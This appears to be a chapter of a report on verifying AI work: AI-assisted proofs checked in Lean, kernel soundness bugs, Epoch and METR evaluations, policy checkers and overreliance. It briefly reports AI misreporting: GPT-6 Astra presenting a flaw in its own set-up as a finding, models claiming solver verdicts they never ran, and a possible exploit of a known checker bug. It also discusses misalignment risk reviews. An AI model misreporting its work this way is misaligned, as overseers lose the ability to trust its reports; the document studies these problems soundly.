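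Sutton's argument is strongest where human insight used to supply the strategy. Models now write planning heuristics that once required an expert, and a general language model generates better candidate programs for ARC-AGI-2 than AlexNot's hand-made search. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, although Alpöge guided the approach and Lean checked the proof. But if Sutton also means that systems should leave out exact checkers, LORIS and LeanPlan are good evidence against him. A checker contains the rules of a domain but no advice on how to solve its problems, so it may not be the kind of component he warns about. Sutton even favours search, which is a symbolic method in most of these systems.

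None of these studies directly compares a purpose-built hybrid with a current reasoning model that can write and run its own solver. The Tufts experiment compared its hybrid with neural robot models, and LeanPlan was compared mainly with classical planners. A fair test would give both systems the same unfamiliar problems and the same budget, and count the cost of building the hybrid.

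## How AI results in research mathematics were checked

In 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical questions that had been open for decades. There were no known answers to compare the results against, so mathematicians had to check them in other ways, from a short calculation to running several proof checkers on 17 million lines of code.

### Results that anyone can recalculate

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian of a map is the determinant of its table of partial derivatives. Near any point where the Jacobian isn't zero, the map is reversible. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), is that a map whose Jacobian is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. For example, the map from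 (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has the Jacobian 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1, and its inverse sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*).

By July 2026, a search with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample in three dimensions. Leaving any extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. To check the example, a reader calculates the determinant and confirms that every term containing a variable cancels. The reader then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Tao describes the example as extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Its correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it or on any explanation the model gave.

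Easy checking doesn't guarantee rapid progress, however. An elliptic curve has an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, which has the solution (3, 5). The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000), another solution in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of special ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

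A searcher can prove that a curve has rank at least 32 by listing 32 solutions and calculating that they are independent. The searches have extended a known method, but no finite list of record curves can answer the main question of whether ranks have a limit. That question is still open and needs a new argument.

### Nine expert readers

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For example, four points give five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side and have sides of length one. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

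The conjecture is about growth, so its disproof has to work for arbitrarily many points, and somebody has to follow a general argument rather than check a single arrangement. Expert readers can also judge whether the argument answers the question Erdős asked, which a proof checker can't do. But several experts can overlook the same mistake, and few people can do this reading.

The shortage matters because AI can now produce papers much faster than experts can read them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October. Having nine people read each paper would take about 6,500 readings. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three of those without any have since been retracted because of a sign error.

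### What Lean's kernel certifies

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean's kernel works out the type of each expression by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If a step gives the function a proof of C instead, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. Other programs help people and models write these expressions, but a mistake in one of them does no harm if the kernel catches it.

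But the kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its name suggests. Xena gives an example named "FermatsLastTheorem", which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, though it has no valid proof. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because then the proof can succeed.

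OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026, and it passed Lean's checks, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The conjecture is about the shortest path along the edges of a polyhedron, in any number of dimensions, from one corner to another. On a cube, for example, opposite corners are three edges apart. The conjecture was that a single polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions limits the length of these paths for every polyhedron.

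A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has to rule out every polynomial bound. A Lean theorem that ruled out only one would prove much less. Francisco Santos had already ruled one out in 2010, when he refuted the original Hirsch conjecture, which proposed a specific formula. Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof of either theorem, so a person has to confirm which one the file contains.

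### The Riemann hypothesis, step by step

The zeta function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½, and so lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from its expected value.

Levent Alpöge's proof, found with Claude, consists of 175,187 Lean files averaging about 97 lines. Two of them contain the whole claim, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. One defines four propositions, including the corresponding claim for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves these and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining files.

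*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* divides the argument into three stages. The hardest uses number theory to limit how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value throughout certain long ranges. The next shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would make the count break this limit, so there are none. The last uses the symmetry of the non-trivial zeros about the line to rule out any to its left.

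A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct by answering four questions that Xena had set out the week before.

The first question was whether the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the definition from Mathlib. It states that if *s* is a complex number with ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Since *n* starts at 0, the second condition excludes exactly the trivial zeros. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to return a value for every input. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis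 more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.

The second question was whether the code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did, and that they got the same exported proof file. Even compiling a project this large can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

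The third question was whether the code proves that exact statement. Volunteers wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. Two independent programs compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function.

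The last question was whether the proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. They checked an inert export, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Sutherland records some hitches, none of which was a rejection of the proof. Older versions of two checkers couldn't check the file because they didn't support one kind of definition. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

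The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, all of which are part of ordinary mathematics. The first treats statements that imply each other as equal, the second allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third allows equivalent objects to count as the same.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports checks of that proof and of a shorter one, which Luke Sernau posted on 25 November with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. The table combines these results with those of Sutherland and the Lean community.

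| | Original proof | Shortened proof |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 17 million lines | About 76,000 lines |
| Files that compiled | All 175,187 | All 794 |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones | The same three |
| Theorems | Five, including Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis | The same five |
| Lean's kernel | Accepted every file | Accepted every file |
| Other checkers that accepted it | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and others | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron |

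Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company behind the proof. This is a minor concern, because ordinary programs produced the verdicts and many other people repeated the checks.

The shorter version rewrites the same argument, so it doesn't prove the theorem by an independent route. But it is a complete proof, over 200 times shorter than the original. If the original files contained a flaw, the theorem would still stand unless the flaw had carried over into the shorter version and six kernels had failed to detect it. Sernau's release also includes a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

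People are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions, none of which it fully proves, although the Lean files contain a complete proof. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the theorem was true before they had a full, readable explanation.

### Why people can read the statement

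A long proof may contain thousands of intermediate results with misleading names or strange definitions. These don't make the final theorem less reliable, because the kernel uses what each result states, not its name. The theorem's meaning depends only on its own wording and the definitions behind it. For the Riemann hypothesis, those definitions are in Mathlib, where experts had already examined them, so a reader can inspect one short statement while the checkers verify the 17 million lines.

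The statements about L-functions needed fresh attention because they were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The general statement covers zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it included real part 0, because one of the simplest L-functions, (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(*s*), has zeros there. Its first factor is zero at every integer multiple of 2π*i*/ln 2, or about 9.06*i*.

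Other formal statements are much harder to read. Xena describes one of the Hodge conjecture that takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

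That author considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but weaker evidence against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

The gap between how fast proofs can be written and how fast people can read them is growing quickly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system generated its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

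### Valid proofs of something else

Some Lean proofs are valid but don't prove the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code that Xena discusses, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but readers might assume it does.

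A Lean check can also cover only part of an argument. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends the method of Alpöge and Claude to further functions. Its Lean code verifies that the main theorems follow from three published results, but does not verify those results. The paper states this, and relying on published theorems is normal in mathematics, but the check offers less assurance than the one for the Riemann hypothesis, which assumes no results from outside Mathlib.

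Sometimes the original problem is misstated. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, on problem 124 in an online collection of Erdős's problems. Within hours, it found a proof and wrote it in Lean. Terence Tao explained on Mastodon that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, so that version followed from a known result. Aristotle had correctly solved this easier version, and the harder one remained open. Comparing the Lean statement with the website's wording would not have revealed the omission, because the website also stated the easier version.

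### Flaws in the checkers

A proof checker is also a program, and it can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

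de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean allows definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For some of these, the kernel skipped a check, so an ill-formed expression could get through and lead to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The same flaw could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture too. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

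The independent checker nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of a separate bug of its own. Kumar used a week-old copy of nanoda, and its developers had already fixed the bug in the current version. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. But de Moura reports that an OpenAI system specialising in security then found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from someone's false theorem, so they don't fully answer Paulson's point. They do show that Lean's kernel and nanoda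 often have different bugs, which is the reason for using both.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that the official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche could still give a wrong result if the software that compiles or runs it is faulty. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method.

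Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have had to get past them, the official kernel and several other programs, so the Riemann proof is very unlikely to have been accepted because of an undetected kernel flaw. Breitner (2026) also reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

### Human guidance and missing failures

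A correct proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had started from two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and looked for a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including some in areas Alpöge didn't know well. The result is very strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert who has prepared for the problem for years, but weaker evidence of what it would do given only the statement.

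An earlier paper on the zeta function, Claude (2026), states more clearly who did what. It credits the argument and its verification to Claude, its listed author. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. It is unclear from these credits how many suggestions Sumner made, or whether Claude would have succeeded without them.

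The published results also can't show how often models succeed, because companies and researchers seldom publish failed attempts. OpenAI's 722 papers would represent a success rate of about 72% if they came from 1,000 problems, but only about 0.7% if they came from 100,000. Choosing problems that seem likely to suit a model would also raise the rate. FrontierMath avoids this gap by counting every problem, but its problems already have known answers. To measure success on open problems, a company could publish a list of problems, the budget and the human help allowed before its model starts work, and then report every outcome.

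## Evidence from working use

The mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof had an exact statement and several programs to test it with. Most tasks come with incomplete instructions and no such programs, and often nobody knows the right answer in advance. Experts can grade the finished work by hand, but this is slow, so samples are small.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. Each task's rubric lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart,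 *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

A score of 65% can overstate how close the models are to automating the work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier requirements, since they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. If a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each item on a ten-item rubric, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance per item to meet all ten about half the time. Real rubric items are neither independent nor equally hard, but a model can still average a fairly high score while producing almost no finished work.

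Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, again grading the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In October, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but they tied on the work tasks.

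With only 11 tasks, the 17-point gap is a rough estimate. If one task went from 0% to 100%, the average would rise by nine points, so two or three tasks could account for most of the gap. Still, the results suggest that people choosing a model for their own work shouldn't rely on a small difference in benchmark scores.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern for any system where a model reviews its own work.

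Epoch removed one task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means the average can stay flat while models take over more of the work.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents more broadly, on 240 freelance projects. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work on each project is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The best result has therefore risen from six projects to 38, though better software around the models may account for some of the increase.

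### A correct run of the wrong experiment

In one of Epoch's tasks, the software worked properly on a badly stated problem. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, when they were caused by a flaw in its own set-up.

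A mistake like this can change a conclusion considerably. If the models would have answered 70% of the questions correctly and the cut-off affected questions at random, counting the missing answers as wrong would lower their score to about 55%. If the hardest questions need the longest working, the cut-off would affect them most, and the result would look like a collapse in reasoning. Apple's puzzle experiments led to a long argument over a similar issue.

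Running the code again would have given the same wrong result. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by counting unfinished answers separately, or by asking why so many runs had stopped at the same length. Both checks require looking at the set-up as well as the output. Outsiders rarely see a company's internal mistakes, so most documented cases of this kind come from tests and research, and nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use.

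Such errors may become a larger share of those that remain. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he reports that the model still does much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Such weaknesses are probably also harder to spot.

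### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are given in human time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

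The 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% one. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*. Newer models have longer horizons, but this pair is enough to show how the two are related. METR's curve has the form

P(success) = σ(*a* · ln(*h*/*t*))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ again converts a number into a probability. GPT-5's two figures imply that *a* is about 0.81. This is a gentle slope. A task has to be five and a half times as long for success to drop from 80% to 50%, so someone who wants the extra 30 points must settle for much shorter tasks.

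The table extends this curve to stricter requirements and compares it with a constant error rate. The constant-rate case assumes that a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right, and that *n* is proportional to the time the task takes a human.

| Required success rate | METR's type of curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
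| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min |
| 95% | 4 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min |

Compounding errors alone would make the 80% horizon less than a third of the 50% one. The actual drop is larger, probably because some tasks are harder for a model than others of the same length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. It can reach 80% overall only on tasks short enough that it always fails at fewer than one in five.

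The last rows of the table are only an illustration. METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, and its whole suite has 228. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so a much smaller set could easily make it look perfect. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score 99% at any length.

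Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyses METR's data on 26 models and finds that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls between two and 30 minutes, so a slight improvement could move it from a few minutes to half an hour.

The 50% horizons are imprecise too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Part of the uncertainty comes from estimating how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's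 data are therefore much better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model can do tasks of a particular length.

The horizons also apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and which a program can score. METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead, and that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

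### What repeated runs reveal

METR now normally runs a model six times on each task, which helps separate tasks that are too hard for the model from tasks it solves inconsistently. Six runs are still too few to establish that a model is dependable. A model with a 90% chance of solving a task would pass all six 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may sometimes fail some of the tasks it solved in every run.

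Developers more often publish the share of tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on one test in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 88% chance of success, the model would solve 99.98% within four. The small shortfall means that the model fails a few tasks much more often than chance would explain.

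These two figures don't show how often Astra solves a task on every attempt. If both come from the same four attempts at each task, the 12% failure rate means 48 failures per 100 tasks. The 0.8% of tasks that Astra never solved account for 3.2 of these, leaving 44.8. If each remaining failure fell on a different task, Astra solved only 54% of tasks all four times. If each affected task had three failures, it solved 84% all four times. The difference matters to a user who acts on the first answer, and a second run would expose only the tasks with inconsistent results.

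### Checking answers against a written policy

Some companies now sell exact checks on a model's answers. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an employer's rules on leave. The service first translates the policy into formal rules and a list of variables, each described in plain language. If the policy gives parental leave to full-time staff after a year's service, the variables might be whether someone works full-time, how many months they have worked and whether they can take leave.

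When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into statements about these variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on something the user hasn't said. For example, "You can take leave because you've been here two years" isn't guaranteed to be true, because the employee may work part-time. The solver's part is exact, but the system also depends on the translations of the policy and of each exchange.

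Amazon advertised the service in 2025 with the phrase "up to 99% verification accuracy". An Amazon research paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reports a more specific measure, soundness above 99%, which means that the system very rarely declares an answer valid when it isn't. The system achieves this partly by translating the same text several times and checking that the results agree.

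A checker with high soundness can still fail to confirm most correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker confirms 300 of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. Its false-positive rate is only 1%, but 699 answers still need to be handled some other way. The soundness figure also assumes that the policy document and its formal version are correct. If the document is out of date, or the formal version wrongly lets part-time staff take leave, the checker will consistently confirm wrong answers.

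The company's staff therefore still have to read the extracted rules and test them on cases with known answers, particularly borderline ones. An employee with exactly 12 months' service is a good test case, because "after a year" could mean 12 months or more than 12. Staff also have to decide how to handle answers the checker can't confirm and statements the policy doesn't cover.

### Explanations can increase misplaced trust

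A person checking an AI's answer can correct an error only if they notice it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Seeing the AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct, and their accuracy was no better than when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

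Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. The two results are compatible if people use an explanation to find errors only when doing so takes less effort than solving the problem themselves.

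Code can also create false confidence. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The models in all three experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the error rates are out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at checking.

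None of these experiments tested a label saying that a solver had verified the answer. Such a label gives readers nothing to check, so it seems more likely to raise their trust than to help them find a mistake. It may also be false, as with the contract verdicts that models attributed to a solver they had not run. Showing the solver's formula in plain English next to the original text would help more.

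### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to rely on a model depends on the cost of a mistake as well as its probability. Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *c* the cost of a check, *m* the share of errors the check misses, *L* the loss from a missed error and *r* the cost of repairing one that the check catches. If the check raises no false alarms, the expected costs are

Without a check: *eL*

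With a check: *c* + *e*(*mL* + (1 − *m*)*r*)

The check is worthwhile when *c* is less than *e*(1 − *m*)(*L* − *r*).

Suppose a model prepares delivery schedules and gets 5% of them wrong. A missed error costs $2,000 and a repair costs $100. A person can review a schedule for $20 but misses 20% of the errors. A program can instead check the schedule against formal constraints for $1. It catches the 80% of errors that break a constraint but misses the 20% where the constraints themselves are wrong. For another $10, a person can read the constraints and catch 80% of the errors the program misses.

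| Approach | Checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total per schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Review by a person | $20 | $4 | $20 | $44 |
| Exact check by a program | $1 | $4 | $20 | $25 |
| Exact check, and a person reads the constraints | $11 | $4.80 | $4 | $19.80 |

The program misses as many errors as the person and is cheaper. But the best result comes from having the person state the problem, which the program can't help with, and having the program handle the execution.

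If reviewers come to trust the model and miss 80% of errors instead of 20%, the second approach costs $101, slightly more than having no check. If the model improves until fewer than about 1.3% of schedules are wrong, even a careful $20 review costs more than it saves. But if a missed error costs $100,000, the review is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.025%. It would take around 12,000 consecutive correct schedules to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low, far more than the tests in this field provide.

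Few tasks have an exact check for everything that matters. A formal proof comes close, since a person needs to read only the statement and its definitions. A data analysis can usually be checked only in part. Another program can recompute the numbers, but someone must still judge whether the data and the method fit the question, as Astra's pilot experiment showed. For these tasks, it makes sense for people to focus on the parts that no program can check.

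A choice of research direction has no exact check, and the error rate is often unknown. An organisation can estimate it by having experts grade a sample of the work without knowing who or what produced it. It can also limit *L* by acting on the model's advice in small, reversible steps. METR writes that some hard-to-verify tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating.

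### A safety argument that depends on limited ability

For catastrophic harm, *L* is so large that no realistic number of successful runs could show that *e* is low enough, so developers need other grounds for thinking that a model is safe. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

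That reason for confidence weakens as models improve, even if their aims stay the same. The month after the review, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.
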